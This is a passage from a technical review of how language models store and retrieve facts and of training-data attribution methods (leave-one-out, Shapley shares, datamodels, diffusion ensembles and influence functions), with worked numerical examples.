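In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) offer an explanation for the mismatch. They studied Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and Alibaba's Qwen3 8B, using 2,000 CounterFact prompts for each model that it answered correctly. For each prompt, they looked for a path, meaning a set of layers that is enough to process the subject's name and from which no layer can be dropped.

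They first found the layer by which the model had finished processing the name. They copied the hidden states for "Angela Merkel" from one layer into all later layers, a step they call locking. If the model still answered "German", the later layers did no further processing of the name that the answer needed. In this example, layer 9 was the earliest layer at which locking left the answer unchanged.

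They then tested which earlier layers the model needed, using a second prompt that asked for Bill Gates's mother tongue. Each layer on a candidate path received Merkel's hidden states from the previous layer on the path, while the skipped layers received Gates's. If the model still answered "German", it did not need the skipped layers. The search started from the embedding (the numbers that represent the name before the first layer) and skipped as far ahead as possible each time. Skipping to layer 5 produced "English", but skipping to layer 4 still produced "German". From layer 4, the search could skip to layer 8.

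To find alternative paths, the researchers repeated the search without requiring the path to finish by the layer that locking had identified. The results were as follows, with the embedding counted as a layer in path lengths:

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Layers in the model | 32 | 36 |
| Average length of the main path | 5.91 | 7.97 |
| Main paths that skip at least one layer | 33.1% | 78.6% |
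| Average final layer of the main path | 4.61 | 7.97 |
| Prompts with an alternative path | 80.1% | 82.7% |
| Average length of the alternative path | 9.47 | 10.47 |
| Average final layer of the alternative path | 13.93 | 18.06 |

Most facts needed several layers, and most could also be reached by a second, longer path. In about a third of prompts, the start of one path worked when joined to the end of the other. Paths that skipped layers were much more typical of Qwen than of Llama, where two-thirds of the main paths were unbroken runs of early layers.

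These results fit those of Hase and colleagues. If an answer depends on several processing steps, an edit that interferes with any of them can change the answer, wherever the fact is stored. For the same reason, a layer on a path may store no part of the fact and only convert the name into a form that later layers can use.

Hochman and colleagues point out that their search tried only some combinations of layers, so there may be many more paths. They also don't know whether the model uses the alternative paths in normal operation or whether these are leftovers from training. The path lengths are more reliable than the depths of the alternative paths. When the researchers filled the skipped layers with Merkel's own earlier hidden states instead of Gates's, path lengths hardly changed, but Llama's alternative paths ended around layer 18 instead of layer 14.

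### Different weights for different questions

All these experiments checked for a fact in roughly the same way, by having the model complete a sentence. Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, tested whether a model uses the same weights for a fact across open questions, fill-in-the-blank sentences, multiple-choice questions and true-or-false statements.

For each fact and question type, they trained a mask that selected a small set of MLP neurons and attention heads. Removing the set had to spoil the answer. When the prompt hid the subject, restoring the set's activations had to bring the answer back. Neither change was supposed to affect other facts, or the same fact in other question types. They found such sets in four models with 7 to 27 billion weights. For countries' official languages in OLMo-2-7B, an open model, removing a set cut accuracy on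 its own question type by 29–89% and affected other question types and other facts by at most 8%.

Since the training rewarded masks for being specific, the sets may leave out weights that every question type uses. Elhelo and colleagues also acknowledge that other weights may contribute to each answer. A second experiment avoids this problem by looking at when models learn facts. The developers of OLMo 3 published copies of the models from throughout training, so the researchers could check when each model learnt each of 230 facts for each question type. If two question types drew on one shared store, a model that knows a fact in one type and can generally handle the other should know the fact in both. This prediction failed in 47.9% of cases for the 7-billion-weight model and 50.3% for the 32-billion-weight one.

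Some of these failures may have a simpler cause, because recognising the right answer in a list takes less knowledge than producing it. Facts learnt by choosing an answer carried over less often than facts learnt by producing one. But the two experiments together make a single shared store unlikely.

Letting the model reason before answering partly made up for the removed parts. In one test on Gemma-2-9B, removing a set cut accuracy by 20–72% when the model answered directly, but by only 12–30% when it reasoned first. But removing the set for a different question type hurt reasoning more than direct answers, which suggests that reasoning draws on several sets.

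Here, the relevant weights depend on how the question is asked, unlike the redundancy that Hochman and colleagues found, where two paths lead to the same answer to the same prompt. Someone looking for the weights that store Merkel's mother tongue would have to specify how they intend to ask about it. Nobody knows yet whether this separation comes from the formats in which the facts appeared in the training documents.

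### Entity cells

Some evidence points the other way. In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) searched for neurons that respond to a particular person, place or other entity regardless of what is asked about it. They call these neurons entity cells, after the "grandmother cell", a hypothetical brain cell that responds to one specific person. For each of 200 well-known entities, they gave seven models prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The location of Donald Trump", then picked the neuron whose activation at the end of the name was strongest and most consistent.

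The clearest results came from Qwen2.5-7B, where 99% of these neurons were in the first six of 28 layers. Multiplying the activation of Barack Obama's neuron by −3 cut the model's score on facts about Obama from 1.0 to 0.12, while its score for Trump stayed at 0.996. Of the 200 neurons, 131 passed this kind of test.

The researchers also tried the reverse. They replaced the name in a question with "X", gave X the average hidden state of many entities, and activated one neuron linked to the original entity. The right answer was then among the model's top five predictions for 63.3% of the questions it could normally answer, compared with 1.8% when they activated another entity's neuron. They chose the strength of activation separately for each entity, so a fixed setting might have given a weaker result. Still, the gap is large, and the same neurons usually responded to misspelt names and names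 in other scripts.

The effect was much weaker in other model families:

| Model | Entities whose neuron passed the suppression test (out of 200) | Of these, entities that passed the activation test |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40 | 5 |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 |

Even in Qwen2.5-7B, some entities share a neuron. One neuron ranked first for both Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid, and another ranked first for both Japan and the Empire of Japan.

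### How compact access and distributed storage fit together

An entity can have its own neuron even if the facts about it are spread across many layers. An MLP neuron always adds the same pattern of numbers to the hidden state, scaled by how active it is. If Merkel had such a neuron, it would add the same pattern whether the question was about her mother tongue or her birthplace. Other weights would have to turn that pattern into "German" in one case and "Hamburg" in the other.

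Suppressing the neuron would block both answers without changing those other weights, so a large effect from one neuron does not mean that it stores the facts. Activating the neuron works only because the rest of the network can still use its output. Yona and colleagues interpret their results the same way, writing that the neurons "gate access to distributed factual circuits".

This account is plausible, but the evidence for its two halves comes mainly from different models. Entity cells are clearest in Qwen2.5-7B, which Hochman and colleagues did not study, and were weaker in the two models they did study. Testing the account requires looking for both entity cells and multi-layer paths in a model where the cells are strong.

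### From a location to a document

Suppose a search identified exactly which weights make a model answer "German" when asked for Merkel's mother tongue. Thousands of training documents may state or imply that fact, including biographies, news reports and interviews. Each would have pushed some of the same weights in similar directions, and a weight's final value does not show which updates produced it.

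A researcher can use ROME to write a false fact into a known layer without any training document. A model may also correctly state a fact that appears in no training document. For example, it could answer "German" when asked for Merkel's native language because it has learnt that she was chancellor of Germany and that German politicians usually grow up speaking German.

Conflicting documents make the problem slightly easier. In *Where Knowledge Collides*, Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026) try to locate conflicting knowledge that language models learned from inconsistent training data. If some documents said that Merkel was born in Hamburg and others said Berlin, a method of this kind might separate the weights behind the two claims, but it couldn't tell apart the documents that said Hamburg.

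## Defining an example's influence and measuring it by leaving data out

Researchers can measure a document's influence by comparing models trained with and without it, which doesn't require finding its trace in the weights. They first have to decide what to compare, because several quantities are called influence and can lead to opposite conclusions about the same document. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) therefore recommends separating the quantity from the method used to estimate it.

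### What to measure

Each definition starts from a query and a number that describes the model's behaviour on it, such as the probability it gives to "German" when asked for Merkel's mother tongue. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, write the leave-one-out effect as:

Inf(z) = m(θ(D)) − m(θ(D∖z))

Here D is the training set, D∖z is the same set without example z, θ(D) is the weights that training on D produces, and m is the number being measured. This measure suits someone who wants to know whether deleting one file would change anything. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022), a survey of the field, points out that even laypeople can understand it.

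The effect of removing a group is the same difference, computed for a set of examples instead of z, such as everything by one artist or from one website. This measure is useful to rights holders with many works and to auditors who suspect a particular source. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek, 2026) proposes a variant that measures how much less certain the model becomes about the query when the group is removed. It gives varied groups higher scores than groups of near-copies.

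The Shapley share comes from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among its members. To apply it to training data, one adds the documents one at a time, trains a new model after each addition, and records how much the score rises when a given document is added. The document's Shapley share is its average rise over all possible orders. The shares add up to the difference between training on everything and training on nothing, which makes them suitable for dividing money. *Data Shapley* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2019) applied the idea to training data. An exact calculation needs a model for every possible subset of the data, so even 20 documents would take about a million training runs.

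Because training involves random choices, a researcher can also average a document's effect over many runs. The average shows how the document tends to affect models of that kind, which helps a developer plan the next one. But as *MAGIC* (2025) points out, it does not show how one particular trained model would have behaved with different data. A dispute about a model already in use may depend on that.

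Searching for the training examples most similar to an output requires no retraining. This is a good way to find possible copies, but it does not show that any of them caused the output. To distinguish similarity from influence, *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) adds documents to its training data that have the same format as the test questions but contain none of the answers. A method that ranks these documents highly is detecting wording rather than influence.

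### Twenty documents that state the same fact

Suppose 20 documents state a fact, and a model learns the fact if its training data include at least five of them. Training has no randomness, and the score is 1 if the model knows the fact and 0 if it doesn't.

Suppose 20 documents state a fact, and a model learns it only if at least five of them are in its training data. Removing any one document leaves 19, so every leave-one-out effect is 0. The model still learns the fact with 15 documents removed, but not with 16 removed. To calculate Shapley shares, the documents are added in random order, and the score rises from 0 to 1 when the fifth is added. Each document is equally likely to be fifth, so each gets a share of 1/20.

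If only five documents had stated the fact, the model would have needed all of them, and the results would look very different:

| | 20 documents | 5 documents |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out effect of each document | 0 | 1 |
| Sum of the leave-one-out effects | 0 | 5 |
| Effect of removing all the documents | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley share of each document | 1/20 | 1/5 |

The documents taught the model one fact in both cases, but their leave-one-out effects add up to 0 in one case and 5 in the other, so these effects are useless for dividing a payment. They are still the right measure for someone who wants to delete one of the 20 documents, because the effect of 0 correctly reflects that the model would still know the fact. From a Shapley share of 1/20, that person might wrongly conclude that the deletion would change what the model knows.

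The choice of unit matters as much as the choice of measure. Suppose one publisher owns 16 of the 20 documents and another owns the remaining four. Adding up the shares of individual documents gives the publishers 80% and 20%. Treating each publisher as a single unit gives the larger one 100%, because its 16 documents are enough on their own and the other four are not.

### Random variation between training runs

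A researcher who retrains a model without one document also sees differences that the document's removal did not cause. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) describes networks that averaged 94.42% accuracy, while some random seeds (the numbers that fix the random choices) gave more than 95%. With long training, the network that did best on one half of the test set was no better than average on the other half. The runs therefore differed mainly in which items they got right, not in overall quality. This makes attribution harder because a query is often about a single output.

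Some invented numbers show the size of the problem. Suppose scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.1, and including a certain document raises the average score by 0.001. A researcher trains n models with the document and n without it. The standard error of the difference between the two averages is 0.1 × √(2/n). For the effect to equal two standard errors, this has to be 0.0005, so:

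n = 2 × (0.1 / 0.0005)² = 80,000

Measuring one document's influence would take 160,000 training runs in total. The measured effect would still be less than two standard errors about half the time, because the true effect is exactly two standard errors. An effect of 0.01 would need only 800 runs per arm, since the number of runs needed is inversely proportional to the square of the effect.

Training both models with the same random choices removes some of the noise. Speck and Shepard did this with their paired models, but the two sets of weights still ended up far apart after a change to a single row of text. *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples* (2021) compared influence scores between networks that differed in starting weights, example order or batch size, and found leave-one-out scores among the least stable. *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In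 Deep Learning* (2023) found that the true effect of retraining varies from run to run, so a good estimate can disagree with a single retraining test. Mlodozeniec and colleagues describe leave-one-out as noisy rather than broken.

### Effects that an average hides

Mlodozeniec and colleagues make the randomness of training part of the definition. They treat each trained model as a random draw from the models that the data could have produced. An example's distributional influence is the difference between the distributions of scores with and without that example in the training data. A researcher can compare the two distributions' means or variances, or compute their Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the scores in one would have to move to match the other.

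These comparisons can give different results. Suppose every run gives "German" a probability of 0.6 when the training data include a certain document. Without the document, half the runs give 0.2 and the other half give 1.0. The mean is 0.6 either way, so the document has no average effect. But removing it makes the probability vary between runs, which raises the variance from 0 to 0.16. The Wasserstein distance between the two distributions is 0.4.

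Mlodozeniec and colleagues found a similar case in a small curve-fitting task. Removing one data point shifted the average prediction most, while removing another shifted it only modestly but made the predictions vary much more between runs. They also found images in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, whose removal changed the variance but hardly changed the mean, and confirmed this by retraining. Such results could help engineers find examples that make training less repeatable. However, the tasks were tiny, and the developers of a large model could not retrain it often enough to see the distribution directly.

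*f-INE* (2025) also accounts for randomness by treating influence as a hypothesis test. Its scores varied 64% less across three training runs than those of LESS, a gradient-based method. This makes them more dependable but doesn't show that they are accurate.

### Training on random subsets

Leave-one-out retraining is wasteful because each run gives information about only one example. Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, got information about many examples from every run:

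1. They trained a model on a random subset of the training data, such as half of it.
2. They recorded the model's output for a chosen test image.
3. They repeated this hundreds of thousands of times with new subsets.
4. They fitted a linear formula that predicts the output from the list of examples in the subset. The formula, called a datamodel, has one coefficient for each training example.

An example's coefficient estimates how much the output changes, on average, when the example is added to a random subset. Ilyas and colleagues expected each prediction to depend on relatively few examples, so they added a penalty that sets many small coefficients to zero.

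They applied the method mainly to CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes with 50,000 training images. The output they measured was the margin by which a model scored the right class above the highest-scoring wrong one. They trained 300,000 models on random halves of the data and 1.5 million on random tenths. This was feasible because training a model on half the data took only 17 seconds on one graphics processor. At that speed, the 160,000 runs in the invented example would take one processor a month.

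A simple linear formula predicted the outputs of trained neural networks well. On new random subsets, its predictions had a correlation of more than 0.99 with the actual outputs, averaged over 100 models per subset. It also predicted the effect of removing chosen groups of 10 to 1,280 images, with a correlation of 0.96.

For each of 300 test images, Ilyas and colleagues then used datamodels to search for the smallest group of training images whose removal would make models misclassify it. For about half of the test images, removing 200 to 250 of the 50,000 training images (at most 0.5%) was enough. For a fifth of them, removing fewer than 40 was enough, whereas the best alternative search method needed more than 600. Retraining confirmed the result for over 90% of the test images.

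The size of the random subsets affects what a datamodel can find. In the example of the 20 documents, one document makes a difference only if the subset contains exactly four of the other 19. The results for the four subset sizes that Ilyas and colleagues used would be:

| Share of the data in each subset | Chance that the model knows the fact | Average effect of one document |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4% | 0.080 |
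| 20% | 37% | 0.218 |
| 50% | 99.4% | 0.007 |
| 75% | almost 100% | 0.000001 |

When the subsets contain 75% of the training data, the documents look as unimportant as they do in a leave-one-out test, but their effect is easy to see when the subsets contain only 20%. Averaging each document's effect over all subset sizes from 0 to 100% gives exactly 1/20, which is its Shapley value.

Ilyas and colleagues report a real case that fits this pattern. For one test image, datamodels from 10% subsets found near-duplicates in the training data that datamodels from 50% subsets missed. The researchers suggest that smaller subsets reveal the effects of larger groups of examples. In other cases, the 50% subsets found similar images that the 10% subsets missed, so no single subset size is best for every query.

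### Switching off parts of an image generator

Dai and Gifford (2026), in *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable*, found a way to leave out any training image without training a new model each time. They studied diffusion models, the most common type of image generator. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it over many steps until an image remains.

Dai and Gifford built diffusion ensembles, which average the predictions of many diffusion models at every generation step. Each model is trained separately on a different part of the data. To find out what the ensemble would have produced without a certain training image, the researchers switch off every model trained on that image and generate again with the same prompt and the same random noise. None of the remaining models was trained on the image, so it cannot affect the result.

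Switching off the components trained on one image must not also switch off every component trained on another. Dai and Gifford therefore give each image its own code of 0s and 1s, with a 1 for each component that trains on it, and every code has the same number of 1s. With four components and two 1s per code, there are six codes: 1100, 1010, 1001, 0110, 0101 and 0011. Removing the image with code 1100 switches off components 1 and 2. The other five codes each have a 1 in the third or fourth position, so every other image still has at least one active component that trained on it.

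The number of codes grows very quickly with the number of components. *Ablation Based Counterfactuals* (Dai and Gifford, 2024) used ensembles of 22 or 24 components in an earlier version of the work. With 22 components and eleven 1s per code, there are 705,432 codes, so training 22 models can replace hundreds of thousands of leave-one-out runs.

### The counterfactual radius

Dai and Gifford call whatever they leave out a "unit", which can be one image, all the images of one person or all the images by one artist. For each generated image, they produced one alternative for every unit in the training set, with that unit left out. The counterfactual radius is the distance between the original image and the alternative that differs most from it. If the radius is small, no single unit made much difference to the image.

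They trained 24 ensembles on sets of 256 to 162,770 images from seven public collections of digits, clothing, everyday photographs, faces and art. For each ensemble, they generated 25 to 100 images and calculated the average radius. They measured distance pixel by pixel and with OpenCLIP, a model that compares images by content.

The average radius shrank as the training set grew, a trend that Dai and Gifford call attribution decay. It roughly followed a power law, which fit pixel distance (R² of 0.85) better than distance by content (0.59). The radius also shrank when they looked separately at ensembles whose units were single images, people or artists.

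Several further tests addressed other explanations:

| Concern | Test | Training images |
|---|---|---|
| Ensembles may behave unlike ordinary models | 1,282 ordinary diffusion models, trained from scratch | 256 and 1,024 digits |
| One image is a smaller share of a larger training set | Data divided into 96 units, so that each removal takes out about 1% | 256 to 8,192 digits |
| Training repeats each image more often when the set is small | The same number of passes through the data | 10,627 and 162,770 faces |
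| Models that follow text prompts may behave differently | Ensembles that generate from prompts | 712 to 162,770 faces |

In every test, the radius fell as the training set grew, and the main result also held with two other measures of distance. Of the 1,282 ordinary models, 1,280 were each trained with a different image left out, and two were trained on the full sets.

A radius of zero is practically impossible when pixels can take any value, because tiny differences always remain. Dai and Gifford therefore trained an ensemble on digits in which every pixel was either black or white. Of the 3,731 digits it generated, 14 had a radius of zero, meaning that leaving out any one training image produced exactly the same digit.

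### When the most similar image is not the cause

The same method can test whether resemblance is a good guide to influence. Dai and Gifford used an ensemble trained on 1,336 artworks, and the training image closest to one of its outputs was *Man in Prayer*, which may be by Robert Campin or Rogier van der Weyden. Leaving out all of Campin's work changed the output considerably. For an ensemble trained on 50,000 artworks, the closest match to another output was a view of Castel Gandolfo by Thomas Jones, but leaving out all of Jones's work hardly changed that output.

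To measure how often resemblance identifies the wrong source, the researchers credited each generated image to the most similar unit in the training data, left that unit out and generated the image again. If the new image was still most similar to the missing unit, the credit was wrong, because the model had produced the likeness without it. Some matches change for unrelated reasons, so the researchers also measured how often a match remained after removing a random unit. The false attribution rate is the share of matches that remained after removing the credited unit, divided by the share that remained after removing a random one. For example, if those shares are 60% and 80%, the rate is 0.6 / 0.8 = 75%.

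The false attribution rate tended to rise with the size of the training set. In two series of ensembles, one trained on subsets of a collection of digit images and the other on subsets of a collection of clothing images, it rose with almost every increase in size. A close match between an output and an image in a large training set is therefore weak evidence that the image influenced the output.

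### What the experiments leave open

Other research supports the idea that large image collections contain a lot of redundancy. In *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations* (2023), Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues filtered a collection of faces for duplicates, then trained two diffusion models on sets of about 100,000 faces each, with no images in common. Given the same noise, the two models produced nearly the same face. Models trained on 100 images or fewer reproduced their training images instead. *Diffusion models under low-noise regime* (2025) repeated the result with another type of diffusion model.

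The length of training matters as well as the size of the training set. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) describes two models trained on separate sets of only 2,048 faces, which also produced nearly identical images until they began to memorise their training data. Dai and Gifford's test with equal numbers of passes only partly addresses the effect of training length.

Random noise has a large effect on any such comparison. In *The role of injected noise in diffusion model generalization*, Emmerling, Günther and Kappel (2026) reused the face models of Kadkhodaie and colleagues, which receive fresh noise at every step as well as at the start. When two runs shared this added noise, the similarity of their images averaged 0.91 on a scale where 1 means identical up to brightness. Without it, the similarity was 0.02. Models trained on only 500 butterflies each also produced similar images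 when they shared noise.

Dai and Gifford also reused the noise, which is the right way to isolate the effect of the data on one particular image. They did so at every training set size, so shared noise alone cannot explain the decay. But the counterfactual radius does not measure how leaving out an artist's work changes the whole range of images a model can produce. An artist may care more about whether users can still get pictures in the artist's style by typing the artist's name. The tests with text prompts used photographs of faces, so they did not test this.

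#### Joint causes

A small radius rules out a large effect from any single unit, but many units may still have caused the image together. For example, removing any one of the 20 documents makes no difference, but the fact disappears when all 20 are removed. Philosophers call this overdetermination, a well-known problem for any test that changes one possible cause at a time.

Dai and Gifford explain attribution decay by saying that the training set contains the important features many times. If they are right, many generated images have joint causes of this kind. Their 2024 paper lists as a limitation that it did not test removing several sources together, and their 2026 paper explicitly leaves open the possibility of attribution to larger groups. In *‘Attribution decay’ complicates the picture of AI-generated images, scientists find* (Yavuz, 2026), Dai similarly says that if all artists withdrew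 their work, the model would not exist.

The test with 96 units removed random groups. Ilyas and colleagues removed an even smaller share of the data but changed many predictions, because they chose the images carefully. Their result may not hold for image generators, since they studied classifiers, which can switch abruptly from one answer to another. Removing carefully chosen groups from a diffusion ensemble would be a much harder test of attribution decay than removing units one at a time.

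#### Special models and modest datasets

The ensembles produced images about as good as those of ordinary diffusion models, but they work differently. In an ensemble of 22 components where each image has eleven 1s in its code, leaving out one image switches off half of the components. Components trained on small datasets are likely to disagree more, so switching off half of them could change the output a lot whichever image is left out. This might exaggerate the radius for small training sets and make the decay look steeper.

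The 1,282 ordinary models best address this concern because they showed the same trend with nothing switched off. But they used only handwritten digits and at most 1,024 training images. The largest ensemble trained on 162,770 images, while some commercial generators train on about a billion, roughly 6,000 times as many. The trend may well continue at that scale, but nobody has measured it.

#### Images that appear many times

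Dai and Gifford acknowledge that even models trained on about a billion images can produce near-identical copies of training images, at a rate of about one in a million. An average radius can be small even if a few outputs depend heavily on one work.

When an image has many copies in the training data, removing one would probably change nothing because the others remain, but removing all of them could change the output completely if the model had memorised the image. Heavily duplicated works could therefore escape attribution decay when all their copies count as one unit, but Dai and Gifford did not test this. They conjecture that removing duplicates before training might make the remaining images easier to credit by reducing redundancy.

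Famous works make it difficult to define the unit to leave out. Yavuz gives the example of David Hockney's painting *A Bigger Splash*. Even if a developer removed every work by Hockney, the training data might still include parodies of the painting and photographs in which it appears. A model might then produce something similar without training on the original. It would be odd to conclude that the painting had no influence, because the parodies would not exist without it.

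#### From "often" to "impossible"

Some coverage greatly overstated the result. The headline of Gizmodo's *Artists Want to Prove Their Work Was Stolen by AI* continues, "A New Study Says That's Impossible", and Olivier (2026), in *IA générative*, also used "impossible" in the headline. Gizmodo added that even when an output looks exactly like an artist's work, removing that work from the training data leaves the output unchanged. This is wrong for memorised images, as Dai and Gifford's own caveat about copies shows.

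The paper's title includes the word "often", but its discussion section overstates the result, as journalists did, by calling attribution "practically impossible" for today's diffusion models. The experiments support the narrower claim that, for diffusion ensembles trained on tens of thousands of images or more, leaving out one image, person or artist usually changes a given output very little.

Yavuz also points out that responsibility for an output is separate from responsibility for the training. A developer may be liable for training the model on the works even if no single work affected an image.

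#### Language models

MIT's announcement of the study, *When AI art has no author* (2026), calls attribution decay in large language models "still an open question". Dai and Gifford expect it in other kinds of model because redundancy is a property of the data. Speck and Shepard's experiment fits that expectation, since the measurable benefit of a single passage had disappeared by the end of training. But they measured how well the model predicted the passage, not whether it had learnt a particular fact from it.

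Text may also contain more information that appears only once. Thousands of documents can teach a model that Angela Merkel speaks German, but only one may contain a private person's telephone number. If the model gives that number, that document is very likely the source. *LMD3* (2024) points out that attribution researchers usually assume a behaviour comes from a small set of examples. That assumption is reasonable for the telephone number but much less so for German grammar or a widely known fact.

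Researchers often design their experiments so that the assumption holds. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, they train a language model on invented facts, so they know exactly which documents contain each answer. This lets them check an attribution method, but success on facts with a few known sources does not show that the method would work on facts repeated thousands of times on the web.

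## Estimating influence without retraining: influence functions

Measuring the effect of leaving data out takes either many training runs or a model built for the purpose. An influence function uses calculus to estimate the leave-one-out effect from one ordinary trained model. Hampel (1974) introduced influence functions in robust statistics, which studies how far unusual data points can distort an estimate. Statisticians later used similar formulas to check regression models, usually on small datasets. A 1980 study by Cook and Weisberg, for example, had 24 data points and ten parameters. Koh and Liang (2017) applied the method to neural networks in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*.

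### Deriving the formula

Suppose training on n examples has found the weights that minimise the average loss R. To see what one example z contributes, change its share of the average by a small amount ε, so that training would minimise R + εL, where L is the loss on z. Since z started with a share of 1/n, setting ε to −1/n removes it. Four steps give the approximate new minimum without any training:

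1. At a minimum, the gradient of whatever training minimises is zero. The gradient of R is therefore zero at the old weights, and the gradient of R + εL is zero at the new ones.
2. If the weights move by a small amount Δ, the gradient of R changes from zero to about HΔ. Here H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of R. It describes the curvature, meaning how steeply the loss rises as the weights move in each direction.
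3. Write g for the gradient of L at the old weights. At the new minimum, HΔ + εg is about zero, so Δ is about −εH⁻¹g.
4. Removing the example means setting ε to −1/n, so the weights move by about H⁻¹g / n.

Multiplying this movement by the gradient of the query's loss, q, gives the effect on the query:

change in the query's loss when z is removed ≈ qᵀH⁻¹g / n

The product qᵀH⁻¹g is the example's influence score.

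The example gradient g measures how hard z was pulling on each weight when training ended. At the minimum, the pulls of all the examples balance, so removing z makes the weights move until the remaining pulls balance again. The inverse Hessian H⁻¹ converts the missing pull into this movement, which is larger in directions where the loss curves less. Koh and Liang describe H⁻¹ as the "resistance" of the other examples. The query gradient q then converts the movement into a change in the query's loss.

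A positive score means that removing the example would raise the query's loss, so the example helped. Koh and Liang's formula has a minus sign because it describes adding weight to an example instead of removing it. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, point out this difference, which can easily lead people to mistake helpful examples for harmful ones when they compare results.

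### Removing one number from an average

If a model has a single weight θ and its loss on a number x is ½(θ − x)², its average loss is lowest when θ is the mean of the training numbers. For the numbers 2, 4 and 9, that is θ = 5. Removing the 9 lowers the mean to 3, so the true change in θ is −2.

The gradient of the loss on 9 is 5 − 9 = −4, and the curvature is 1 everywhere, so the formula predicts a change of −4/3 ≈ −1.33. The error comes from step 3, which leaves out how g changes as the weight moves. Removing the 9 also removes its third of the curvature, and dividing −4/3 by the remaining two-thirds gives the correct change, −2.

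The gap closes as the data grow. Repeating the three numbers 10 or 100 times keeps the mean at 5, and removing a single 9 then gives:

| Numbers in the list | True change in the mean | Predicted change |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −2 | −1.333 |
| 30 | −0.1379 | −0.1333 |
| 300 | −0.01338 | −0.01333 |

The prediction is too small by a fraction of 1/n, because one example contributes 1/n of the curvature. With a million numbers, the error would be one part in a million.

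Estimating the effect of removing a group is harder, because the formula adds up the individual predictions. For the original three numbers, it predicts a change of +0.33 for removing the 4 and −1.33 for removing the 9, so it predicts −1 for removing both. The true change is −3, since only the 2 remains. Adding up scores also fails when examples jointly cause an effect, as with the 20 documents that state the same fact.

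### Why curvature matters

Leaving out the Hessian and taking the dot product of the two gradients would require much less computation, but it can rank training examples wrongly. Suppose a model has two weights, and the loss has a curvature of 100 along the first and 1 along the second. The query gradient is (1, 1), example A has the gradient (10, 0), and example B has (0, 1). The dot product gives A a score of 10 and B a score of 1. Including the inverse Hessian changes the scores to 0.1 and 1, so B has more influence than A.

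| | Example A | Example B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain dot product | 10 | 1 |
| Influence score | 10 / 100 = 0.1 | 1 / 1 = 1 |

The dot product is ten times larger for example A than for example B, but the influence score is ten times larger for B. Example A has a large gradient on a weight that other examples strongly constrain, so removing A would barely change that weight. Removing B would have a larger effect because, although its gradient is small, it acts on a weight that little else constrains.

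Koh and Liang trained logistic regression, a simple classifier, to tell handwritten 1s from 7s. When they left the Hessian out of the influence calculation, every 7 in the training data seemed to help the model recognise a new 7, because pixel values are never negative and so neither are their dot products. Once they included the Hessian, many of the 7s turned out to be harmful.

Another experiment used logistic regression to predict which of 20,000 diabetic patients would return to hospital. The researchers removed 20 of the 24 young children from the data, leaving four, three of whom had returned. The model then made mistakes about many other children. Although the model was small enough to read in full, its weights did not reveal the cause, since 14 of the 127 features had larger weights than the one marking a patient as a child. Influence scores revealed it by showing that, for a child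 the model got wrong, each of the four children in the training data was 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patient.

### Flat directions and damping

Dividing by a curvature close to zero can make small gradients add a lot to an example's score. Suppose the two-weight model had a third weight with a curvature of 0.0001, and the query and an example each had a gradient of only 0.01 there. That weight would add 0.01 × 0.01 / 0.0001 = 1 to the example's score, as much as example B's whole score. Large networks have many directions with curvature close to zero, in which the weights can move without changing the outputs much.

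The usual remedy is damping, which adds a constant λ to the curvature in every direction. This has the same effect as penalising movement away from the trained weights. A λ of 0.01 would cut the third weight's contribution from 1 to 0.01.

Too much damping, however, removes the benefit of using the Hessian. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) set λ to a tenth of the average curvature in each layer. With curvatures of 100 and 1, λ would be 5.05, and A and B would score 0.095 and 0.165. They would tie at a λ of 10, and above that A would score higher, as it does with the plain dot product. Too little damping is also harmful. Deng and colleagues cite experiments in which very small values of λ made scores much less accurate, and they note that λ is hard to choose without knowing the true answers.

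The Hessian of a network can also contain negative curvature, which would reverse the sign of a contribution. Researchers therefore usually replace it with the Gauss–Newton matrix. This matrix is computed as if the network's outputs changed linearly with the weights, so it includes only the curvature of the loss as a function of those outputs. For the standard losses, this curvature is never negative.

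### What the calculation costs

The gradient of a model with 8 billion weights has 8 billion entries. At 16 bits per entry, one example's gradient takes up 16 GB, and the gradients of a million examples would take up 16 petabytes. The full Hessian would have 8 billion rows and columns, or 64 billion billion entries, and the work of inverting a matrix grows with the cube of its width.

Calculating H⁻¹q first, once for each query, saves a lot of computation because each training example then needs only its own gradient and one dot product.

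Koh and Liang calculated H⁻¹q without writing out H, using a method called LiSSA. It starts with the gradient and repeatedly corrects it. For a single weight with a curvature of 0.5 and a gradient of 1, the right answer is 1 / 0.5 = 2. Each step multiplies the current estimate by 1 − 0.5 and adds 1, which gives 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on. Flat directions take much longer. With a curvature of 0.01, the right answer is 100, but the estimate is only about 64 after 100 steps. In a network, each step takes at least as much computation as a gradient, LiSSA may need thousands of steps, and the whole process has to be repeated for every query.

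### K-FAC

Grosse and colleagues fitted a simplified curvature matrix once and reused it for every query. They applied influence functions to language models with up to 52 billion weights, whereas the largest model in earlier work on influence functions had 300 million. Their method builds on Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (K-FAC), which Martens and Grosse (2015) devised to speed up training.

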